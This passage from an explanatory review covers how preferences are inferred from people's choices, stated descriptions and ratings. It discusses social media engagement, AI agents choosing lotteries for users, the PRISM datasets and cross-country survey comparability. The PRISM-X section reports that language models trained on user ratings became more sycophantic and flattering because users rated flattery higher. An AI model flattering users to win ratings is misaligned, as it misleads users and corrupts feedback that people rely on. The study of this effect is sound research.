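Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the result makes the problem hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a developer could build in. The usual assumption is that people are more or less trying to get what they want. It rules out the interpretation that Leo wants coffee, and it is probably enough for choices about drinks.

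Smoking is a harder test. Suppose a cigarette would give Mina 4 units of pleasure this evening and do c units of harm to her health later, and she multiplies future effects by a weight w. She buys it if 4 is more than w × c. Her purchase fits c = 2 and w = 1, which would mean smoking is worth it to her, but it also fits c = 6 and w = ½, which would mean the harm is greater than the pleasure and she gives it too little weight.

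More data can narrow this down. If Mina decides on Monday about Tuesday's packet, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the weight affects them equally and she refuses if c is more than 4. If she refuses on Monday but buys on Tuesday, c must be more than 4 and w less than 1, which excludes the first explanation. If the researcher also assumes that w is ½, c must be between 4 and 8.

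But this reasoning assumes that Mina judges the pleasure correctly on Monday. If she forgets how strong the craving will be, her refusal could be the mistake and her purchase the better guide to what she wants. Asking her would help if she knows what she wants and says so, but someone who got everything backwards would also give the wrong answer.

A developer who makes the wrong assumption can become more confident in a false conclusion. The random utility model treats mistakes as random, so if Mina buys a packet of cigarettes on 30 evenings in a row, a system that uses the model will infer that she strongly prefers smoking to being healthy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes can mislead such systems. They add that ideas of what counts as rational differ between cultures, and that one person's ideas can change with the order of the questions.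 Modest assumptions therefore work well when people mostly agree about what a mistake is, and less well for habits like Mina's, where people disagree about whether the behaviour is a mistake.

### When longer visits mean less satisfied users

Social media companies face this problem whenever they treat clicks or viewing time as a sign that a user wants more of the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The empty bowl doesn't show whether the guests loved the crisps or were hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

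In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post, the impulsive side carries on to the next one with probability p, which the researchers call the content's moreishness. If it doesn't, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. The thoughtful side remains interested after each post with probability q. While it is interested, a post is worth v on average, and every post costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. The expected number of posts in a visit and the benefit to the thoughtful side are:

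posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the thoughtful side is interested. The second covers the extra posts that the user views only on impulse. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Posts per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
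| Holds interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A company that saw visits grow from five posts to eight couldn't tell whether the benefit had risen to 8 or fallen to 2. If it made the content any more moreish than in the last row, the benefit would become negative and the user would stop visiting. Visits would therefore keep getting longer until the user suddenly quit.

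Moreish content isn't always bad, because it can also be more enjoyable. If q is 0.8 and v rises by 0.8 times p, the benefit increases from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5, but falls to 4.2 when p is 0.8. Visits keep getting longer as p rises.

The model shows that this can happen even if a company wants only to make its users happy, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones, although Mina's purchases didn't show which preferences were real. On that assumption, whether people choose to return is better evidence than how long they stay, because the thoughtful side decides whether to visit.

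### Asking users about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

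The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
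| Wish to see more such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked their tweets than when the newest came first. By that measure they preferred the algorithm, but when asked, they said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall and its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, though not to everything they wanted.

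Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, so asking users what they wanted exposed them to fewer opposing views than following their clicks did. The third feed also contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the algorithm's feed, but about as much towards the other side. Users' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between these feeds.

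This comparison was exploratory, and each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by the algorithm. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had been larger. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion, with ranking by stated preferences showing people less content from their own group. People may avoid political opponents more deliberately than they favour others of their own race or religion.

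Many tweets had tied ratings, and the researchers first broke the ties at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. This rule came from the researchers' own judgement about what a good feed should contain, not from users' clicks or answers.

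## Statements and choices compared as instructions for AI systems

An AI assistant can learn what its user wants from a description the user writes or from a record of the user's choices. Several recent studies collected both from the same people, gave each to an AI system and counted how often the system correctly predicted their later choices or ratings. In most of these studies the choices had no real consequences for the participants, so they are stated preferences, like the descriptions. They still differ from the descriptions in scope, because each choice concerns one particular case and a description has to cover cases the person hasn't seen yet.

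### A prompt against 13 choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment with real money. The researchers analysed the answers of 267 American adults who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Later they chose from 13 new, similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these answers to score the AI.

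At the end, the researchers picked one lottery at random from four sets of 13 and played it for real. Participants had chosen for themselves in one set. In the other three, an AI had chosen for them using their earlier choices, their prompt, or whichever of the two they had told it to use, so a vague prompt could cost them money.

The AI was Claude Opus 4.5.

| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices it predicted |
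|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Claude predicted slightly better from choices than from prompts. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only one more correct prediction in about 33. Two of the harder choices were enough to equal the prompt, but two easy ones were not, because nearly everyone answers those alike. Claude predicted later choices about as well as a standard economic model of risk, which got 75% right from the same 13 choices.

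Claude's prompts show that a text can convey nearly all the information in the choices. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" much more often, while participants wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words, but some participants may have made less effort, since short prompts are quicker to write. AI systems also differ in how well they write prompts. GPT-5.4 predicted 71% of choices using its own prompts and 74% using Claude's.

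### Choices that are hard to describe

Some of the lotteries tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Nora would show this pattern if she preferred $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but preferred a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30.

Under expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, Nora's first choice means that u($30) is more than 0.8 × u($40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40), so she should have taken the 25% chance of $30. Many people choose as Nora does, perhaps because certainty has a special appeal that is lost when both options are risky.

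In a second version, Nora chooses between a certain $30 and a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Taking away a 75% chance of $30 from both options leaves the same choice as before, between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. According to the theory, removing something that both options share shouldn't change her preference, but it often does.

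Participants had four opportunities to reverse their preference in either direction. Three quarters did so at least once, and 23% three or four times. For each additional reversal, accuracy in predicting a person's later choices was 4.1 percentage points lower for the AI with the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the AI with the choices. Among people who never reversed, the two AIs were about equally accurate.

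Ellis and Huang suggest that people like Nora have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory needs to describe only how much they value different sums, but Nora also needs to describe how she treats probabilities, which her choices already show. Some reversals are probably errors. A person who chose at random would reverse twice in four opportunities on average, and no method could predict their choices. But random error doesn't easily explain why predictions based on prompts lost more accuracy than predictions based on choices.

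### Which method people trust

After writing their prompts, participants decided whether an agent acting for them should use the prompt or their choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the method that turned out better, which was not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most participants (82%) picked the method they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. People who picked the prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. People who picked their choices greatly overestimated how much better those would do.

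They had seen no results when they decided, and people often misjudge what drives their own choices. But the 56% may overstate how mistaken they were. Claude's predictions from the two sources differed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three in 13, so one or two lotteries could decide which method came out better. Even someone who knew which method worked better for them in the long run would often have seemed wrong.

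Helping to build an agent may also make people trust it too much. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 British people correct and test AI agents meant to represent them in decisions about household energy. Most came to feel well represented by their agent, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. When people and agents then answered the same questions separately, their answers only sometimes matched, and the agents were more decisive and more like one another than the people were. The study is small, but its participants had far more influence over their agents than someone who writes one prompt, and they still missed many of the differences.

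If a developer supplies both kinds of evidence, the AI has to choose between them when they conflict. In such cases Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the companies' training methods explain the difference. If so, the choice of model partly determines whether the AI follows a user's words or past behaviour.

### Where descriptions hold their own

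Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then showed each person 100 pairs of short literary passages and had them choose one from each pair. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 76% of the other ten. The best model based on survey answers was trained on other readers' answers and choices, and it predicted about 63% of new readers' choices from their answers.

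However, the 76% is probably too high. The researchers trained each model for ten rounds and kept the round that scored best on the ten test choices. If each round were an independent set of guesses, the best of ten would score about 74% on average, even though guessing is right only half the time. Successive rounds of training resemble one another, so the selection raised the score by less than that, but a simpler method without it predicted only 62% of the same choices. The survey-based model had a similar fault, though chance affected its score less because its test sets were larger. When Chung and colleagues instead put the evidence in a prompt to an OpenAI language model, it predicted 61% of choices from the survey answers and about 56% from five example choices. These results don't show that choices predict literary taste much better than descriptions do.

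People can also describe what they want better when they have help. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found that people's answers to a language model's questions were often more informative than prompts they wrote alone or examples they labelled. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a chatbot that asked people to comment on a few examples of an agent's behaviour, guessed their criteria and suggested others. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios.

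| Task | People | AI given the dialogue | Network trained on 30 of the person's labels | Network trained on everyone's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an agent picking apples respectful? | 21 | 68% | 59% | 48% |
| Whom should a self-driving car spare? | 9 | 65% | 79% | 77% |

The dialogue did better on respect, where participants meant different things by the word. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others combined as many as seven considerations. In the driving dilemmas, which came from the Moral Machine, people agreed more and the labels worked better. The comparison may favour the dialogue, because participants labelled the test scenarios after talking to the chatbot, and several had changed their idea of respect during the conversation. The dialogue may therefore have helped to form the judgements it was used to predict.

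### The PRISM dataset

Most people's requests to an assistant have little to do with lotteries or apple orchards. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains statements and ratings from 1,500 people about ordinary conversations. It is the source of the earlier examples of people asking for truthfulness and of annotators scoring the same reply differently.

Participants first used sliders to show how important it was that AI be, for example, factual, creative or safe, and described in their own words how it should behave. Then they held about six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated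 highest. Kirk and colleagues call these ratings contextual preferences, because "revealed preference" has a stricter meaning in economics.

No single model suited everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. When the researchers drew panels to choose one model for everyone, small panels were more likely than large ones to choose a model that the wider population liked less, and all-male panels tended to choose worse models for everyone else. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and the models had instructions to keep their answers to about 50 words, so the results may not apply to longer answers.

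### What people say matters and what they rate highly

If Omar says that facts matter most to him, he should give higher ratings to factual answers. To check this, a researcher has to decide how to measure whether an answer is factual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to show how much the result depends on that decision. They analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants and compared only answers to the same message, so that the subject and the rater's general strictness could not affect the result.

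One measure was based on the text of the answers. For "factual and informative", it counted numbers and capitalised words, and for presenting several viewpoints, it counted phrases that introduce them. Another measure was based on perceptions, and gave all of a model's answers the average score that other participants had given that model for the attribute.

When attributes were measured from the text, an attribute's weight in people's ratings rose by only 0.08 points on the 100-point scale for each standard deviation of extra priority they gave it, which could easily be chance. When attributes were measured by other people's perceptions, the weight rose by 0.93 points. Omar would therefore tend to prefer models that other people found factual, but not answers with more numbers in them.

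A researcher who used only the text measures might have concluded that Omar doesn't know what he wants. The measures were probably at fault, because most of them had little to do with what people noticed. For example, participants gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, yet phrases urging caution hardly affected their ratings and did not make answers seem safer. Averaging over many people also makes perceptions a less noisy measure, so part of the improvement may be statistical. But the relation disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with a different attribute, such as creativity with safety, so it does not just reflect a general preference for good models.

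The survey had not covered some of the features that affected ratings most. An answer one standard deviation longer than average for its prompt scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings also raised scores, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered them. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, whether or not they were. That isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer answer can contain more useful information, especially when the limit is about 50 words. But a model trained on such ratings could learn to write longer answers without adding information. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them.

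Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in other conversations, including later ones, but the priorities they set on the sliders did not detectably predict the weight they gave it. An assistant would learn more about length from "keep it short" than from a user's ranking of helpfulness and creativity.

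### Why personal information added so little

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time. Adding information about the individual made little difference.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's requests about answers in other conversations | +0.13 |
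| Which models the person had rated highly before | +0.13 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text measures | −0.23 |
| Age, gender and similar facts, with experience of AI | −0.55 |
| A better model of everyone, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means 13 more correct predictions in 10,000. Neither asking people nor watching them improved predictions much, so the advantage of choices in the lottery experiment did not appear in conversations.

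The analysis did find stable differences between participants, particularly in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to measure these differences for each person. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the same weight from each half, the two estimates had almost no correlation (0.02 on average). In simulations where people differed by the amount the analysis suggested, the correlation was still below 0.05. The lottery questions were much better suited to measuring a person's preferences because they all varied the same few things. A person's conversations with an assistant are harder to compare because they can be about subjects as different as abortion and recipes.

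### Back after two years

In 2025, 530 of the original participants returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). When they saw the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is impressive, since the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but showing people their old text encourages them to agree, and people readily accept even answers they never gave. When given the chance, 46.8% edited the description. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about half the length of a typical 40-word description. Asking people to write a new description before seeing the old one would have been a stricter test.

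Participants then talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The first was Meta's ordinary Llama model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's combined PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a short code for each person, so that it could adapt to them. The fourth was an ordinary Llama model with a prompt describing the participant, using either basic facts such as age or a summary of their statements and past conversations.

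| Version | Favourite after the first answer | Rating compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. The personal code added about 1.5 points out of 100 and did not significantly change which model people ranked first after a full conversation. As in the prediction study, a few conversations per person seem to have shown more about what people share than about how they differ.

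The poor result for prompts is weaker evidence against descriptions than it looks. The models were small, and the prompted ones wrote the shortest answers. Each additional 100 characters in the first answer raised the odds that a participant would choose it by 57%. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to come first. The summaries also mixed people's statements with their past ratings, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two.

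Training on ratings affected sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, as well as length. Another AI model scored the answers for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and the trained models scored half a point higher than the others. They also scored 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with either tendency, although specific, tailored content raised ratings more. An answer one point higher in sycophancy received 2.3 more rating points than others of the same length. A company that keeps training on such ratings could therefore make its assistant more flattering each time, even if no user asks for flattery.

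The measures of preference did not always agree. The model people rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for 72% of the time. But signs of interest, such as which model people wrote to first, matched those explicit judgements in only about 30% to 39% of cases, when guessing would have matched 25%. An assistant that inferred preference from attention would often have picked the wrong model.

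### Simulated users

Developers often test personalised assistants on simulated users, because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, play each participant based on that person's demographic details and self-description. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they put the four versions in the same overall order as the people did.

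The simulated users were much worse at representing individuals. They picked a participant's favourite version 32% of the time, and 40% of the time when shown the participant's own conversations. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the version listed first in their instructions as best in 45% of cases, although the order was random. Real users showed only a slight preference for the last position.

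In conversation, simulated users also favoured safe policy debates such as remote work, while only real people raised subjects such as abortion and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. Simulated users were far more flattering, which changed how the assistants replied. A more recent model with more information about each person might simulate people better. But a developer who tested an assistant only on simulated users like these could learn which version was more popular without learning whether it suited any particular person.

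### What later choices leave out

Most of these studies judge a method by whether it predicts what people later choose or rate highly. That gives choice data an advantage, particularly in the lottery experiment, where many of the later questions were slightly altered copies of earlier ones. A written principle such as "never risk money I need for rent" might be more useful in a situation unlike any the person has faced, but the experiment did not test that.

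The measure also counts every choice as correct. If Nora came to see her reversal as a mistake, an agent that avoided it would still lose a point. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when people act against their long-term wishes or try to make a good impression.

People's judgements after they have seen the consequences are another possible standard. In *RLHS* (2025), participants rated an assistant's help with a shopping decision, then rated it again after learning the outcome. Satisfaction with a model trained on immediate ratings fell significantly. A model trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account received slightly lower ratings at first but higher ones in hindsight.

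Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in everyday life in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a conversation with an AI system, then prompted them again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants reconsidered 71 of 182 conversations. Their judgements of trust and relevance changed most. When they revised their trust in an answer, they usually lowered it, often because they had since checked other sources. With only eight participants, the size of the change is very uncertain, but the original ratings could not have reflected what participants learned from those checks.

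## Survey answers compared across countries

A user in Canada and a user in Japan may both rate their trust in an AI system's answer at 4 out of 5 but trust it to different degrees. The question may sound stronger in one language, or people in one country may avoid the ends of a scale. Surveys of values have the same problem. The World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981, interviewed more than 300,000 people in 99 countries between 1995 and 2014, and researchers use the average answers to rank countries. Such a ranking makes sense only if a question relates to the value in the same way in every country, a condition called measurement invariance.

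### Intercepts and loadings

In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) set out the usual model of an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is how much the person really cares about something. The loading is how far the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the value is zero, so a higher intercept raises everyone's answers. The error varies from person to person and averages about zero in a large sample.

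Suppose people in two countries, A and B, rate how important it is to obey rules. On average they care equally, with a value of 3, but the question sounds milder in country B's language, so more people there strongly agree with it.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Loading × value | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Average answer | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The averages of countries A and B differ by half a point although their values are the same. Equal averages would also be misleading. If country A also averaged 4.5, its value would be (4.5 − 1.6) / 0.8, or about 3.6, compared with 3 in country B.

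Researchers can still compare the gap between two groups in one country with the same gap in another. If older people in both countries value rules one unit more than younger people do, both surveys will show a gap of 0.8 points, because the intercept cancels out. But if the loading in country B were 0.4, the gap there would look half as large.

| Level of invariance | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
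|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the value | No scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The loadings and intercepts as well | Average values |

Researchers need several questions about the same value to test for these levels. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then require equal loadings, and finally equal intercepts. If the model fits much worse after a step, they conclude that the loadings or intercepts made equal in that step differ between countries. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit and a drop of more than about 0.01 counts against invariance.

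The test can detect a question that behaves differently from the others, but not a bias that affects all of them equally. If some habit raised every answer in country B by half a point, and all the questions had the same loading, the model would treat the rise as a real difference in values.

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found what looks like a real-world counterexample to Leitgöb and colleagues' claim that invariance guarantees comparable measures. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries in the European Social Survey replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust in other people and in politics fell in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned, while the other countries saw no such drop. Yet the invariance test found fewer differences between countries in that round than in the rounds before and after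 it.

### Translation and response styles

Translation can affect both the intercept and the loading. If a translator replaces "important" with a word closer to "essential", fewer people will agree strongly, which lowers the intercept. If the word for "obedience" also covers good manners, the answers will partly measure something else, and the loading may change. Survey teams often ask a second translator to translate the questions back into the original language. This can reveal a wrong word but may miss a slight difference in strength.

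Response styles differ between countries as well. In 1995, Chen, Lee and Stevenson compared how students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the ends more often than any other group. These habits did not generally change how the groups compared on particular questions, but they could matter more where countries' averages are closer together. Centring each person's scores doesn't remove a preference for the midpoint.

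### The reference-group effect

People may also judge themselves by the standards of those around them. A man who is 175 cm tall may call himself tall in a country where the average is 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm may call himself short where the average is 183 cm. If people rate their values this way, a survey will understate the differences between countries or even reverse them. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect.

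In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues suspected that questionnaires can hide differences between cultures because people rate themselves against those around them. Scholars of many kinds describe East Asians as more concerned with their group and North Americans as more independent, but only 42 of 76 comparisons in published questionnaire studies went in that direction, when chance alone would produce 38. The researchers then showed 14 academic specialists on Japan the 23 statements in a widely used questionnaire. A majority agreed with the usual view on every statement, and at least 95% did so on 16 of them.

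The researchers gave the full questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone answered three versions. One asked whether each statement was true of them, another asked them to compare themselves with most Japanese people, and the third asked them to compare themselves with most North Americans. The researchers analysed the answers to those 16 statements, and all 23 statements produced the same pattern.

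| Standard of comparison | Independence | Concern for the group |
|---|---|---|
| None given | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
| People in the other country | Canadians higher, by a wider margin | Japanese higher |
| People in their own country | No significant difference | Canadians higher |

The standard clearly affected the answers. But people who compare themselves with foreigners may be repeating a stereotype, so Heine and colleagues also examined ordinary questionnaires, which mentioned no standard, from about 1,700 people, mostly students. Canadians of European descent were more independent and less group-minded than Canadians of Asian descent. Japanese people who had spent time in a Western country were also more independent and less group-minded than those who had not. Between the two countries, however, Canadians scored higher on both independence and group-mindedness,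 which did not fit the expected pattern.

Heine and colleagues argue that differences between people show up within a country because they share a standard. People within a country also tend to share a response style, and a habit of agreeing with statements could explain why Canadians scored higher on both scales. That habit would not explain why the gap between independence and concern for the group was no larger in Canada than in Japan. The study is therefore good evidence that people's standards affect their answers, though the differences within countries were small, accounting for 1% to 4% of the variation.

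A more recent paper, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, tests the idea on social status. If people compared themselves only with their neighbours, average self-rated status should be unrelated to national wealth. But in two international surveys, people in richer countries rated themselves clearly higher. Local standards therefore don't erase all differences between countries, though they could still shrink them. Heine and colleagues never claimed that people judge themselves only by comparison. People can also see signs of wealth in other countries more easily than they can see how much foreigners care about loyalty.

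People's circumstances can affect their answers in another way. Peng, Nisbett and Wong, whose work Heine and colleagues discuss, suggested that people may value what they lack. They noted that Chinese Singaporeans were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals", while Americans were more likely than Chinese people to value humility. If people do value what they lack, their answers could be sincere and still be a poor guide to how people in each country live.

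### What the tests have found

Schwartz's questionnaires usually pass the test for equal loadings but not for equal intercepts. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed answers to the European Social Survey's 21 portraits from 20 countries and could separate only seven values instead of ten. The loadings were similar enough to compare how values related to age or attitudes across countries, but researchers could compare average scores only within smaller sets of countries.

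The newer questionnaire, which measures 19 values, did better. Jan Cieciuch and colleagues tested it in eight countries and found equal intercepts for ten of the values. All 19 met the looser standard of approximate invariance, which allows small differences between countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch later tested a revised version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found equal loadings for almost all the values.

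Comparing countries has been more difficult with the World Values Survey, especially on the index of emancipative values. The political scientist Christian Welzel built it from 12 questions to measure how much people value freedom and equality. The questions cover autonomy (such as wanting children to be independent), equality between women and men, choice (accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality) and voice (such as protecting free speech).

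José Alemán and Dwayne Woods concluded in 2016 that the index was not comparable across countries. They could not get their model to produce estimates for all 98 countries at once, so they compared four groups of countries, three of them Western. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports the same difficulty in an earlier attempt with Hermann Dülmer. The failure to produce estimates is, on its own, weak evidence that the index is not comparable, because such models often fail when there are many groups.

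*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) reports a stronger test, which divided the survey's countries into Welzel's ten cultural zones, such as Latin America and the "Islamic East". The full model did not fit well in any zone, and only the three questions about choice were closely related in all of them. The fit index for those three questions fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when Sokolov required equal loadings, and to 0.557 when he also required equal intercepts. A model with three questions has enough adjustable numbers to fit any answers, so the initial 1.000 is not evidence for the model. The three questions did, however, pass a test of approximate invariance.

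Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, also tested two sets of World Values Survey questions about what democracy means, and reports that the set on liberal ideas did considerably better than the set on authoritarian ones.

| Questions | Groups compared | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's 21 portraits | 20 countries | Equal loadings, for seven values |
| Portraits for 19 values | 8 countries | Equal intercepts for ten values, approximately equal for all 19 |
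| Revised portraits for 19 values | 49 cultural groups | Equal loadings for almost all values |
| Emancipative values, all 12 questions | 10 cultural zones | None |
| Emancipative values, choice only | 10 cultural zones | Approximately equal intercepts |
| Liberal ideas of democracy | Countries in one survey wave | Same structure, some equal loadings |
| Authoritarian ideas of democracy | Countries in one survey wave | None |

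### The dispute over emancipative values

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who long led the World Values Survey, replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that researchers should judge an index mainly by its links with outside measures, such as how democratic a country is, rather than by whether answers to its questions correlate with one another. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that methodologists reject indexes that have strong links with outside measures of the kind expected.

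On this view, answers to the questions don't have to correlate. Bratt gives the example of a survey that adds up how much beer, wine and spirits people drink. The total measures alcohol consumption even if wine drinkers rarely drink beer. Similarly, a country's emancipative score could be the sum of several freedoms that people support for separate reasons. Statisticians call such an index formative, as opposed to a reflective one, in which a single underlying value causes all the answers.

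Drinks can be added up by their alcohol content, but it is less obvious why support for divorce and support for free speech should add up to one quantity. Bart Meuleman and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating the index this way. Sokolov adds that the parts of the index relate differently to political outcomes, including effective democracy. A strong link between the total and an outcome may therefore hide which part is responsible.

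Welzel and colleagues also argue, in *Non-invariance?* (2021), that failed tests result largely from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points, not from cultural differences in how people understand questions. Suppose half the people in one country accept divorce and half accept homosexuality. The correlation between the two answers can be as high as 1. In another country, half accept divorce but only 5% accept homosexuality. Even if everyone in that 5% also accepts divorce, the correlation can't exceed about 0.23. The loadings will differ although both populations understand the questions in the same way.

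This may explain some of Sokolov's results. In three Western zones, he had to leave out the question of whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce, probably because so few people there agree. In the countries that fitted the choice model worst, all of them mainly Muslim, acceptance of homosexuality was generally much more weakly correlated with acceptance of divorce and abortion. Sokolov suggests religion as the reason, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances. But near-universal disapproval of homosexuality would also weaken the correlation, because the answers would vary so little, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

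The arithmetic shows that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently, but it doesn't show that the averages are comparable. For that, Welzel's side relies on correlations between the averages and measures from outside the survey, which bias can also produce. Suppose people in more democratic countries feel freer to tell an interviewer that they accept homosexuality, and this raises the average answer there by one point. The averages would then correlate with democracy even if acceptance were the same in every country.

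| Country | True average value | Bias | Average answer | Democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | +1 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 5 | +1 | 6 | 4 |

The true values correlate with democracy at 0.45, but the answers correlate with it at 0.95. A researcher who judged the index by its correlations with outside measures would therefore prefer the biased answers. Sokolov showed with simulated data that bias can strengthen correlations between country averages. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) found that bias affected such correlations in two more simulations and in real data on the choice questions. They agree with Welzel that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly, but conclude that finding the expected correlations doesn't rule out bias.

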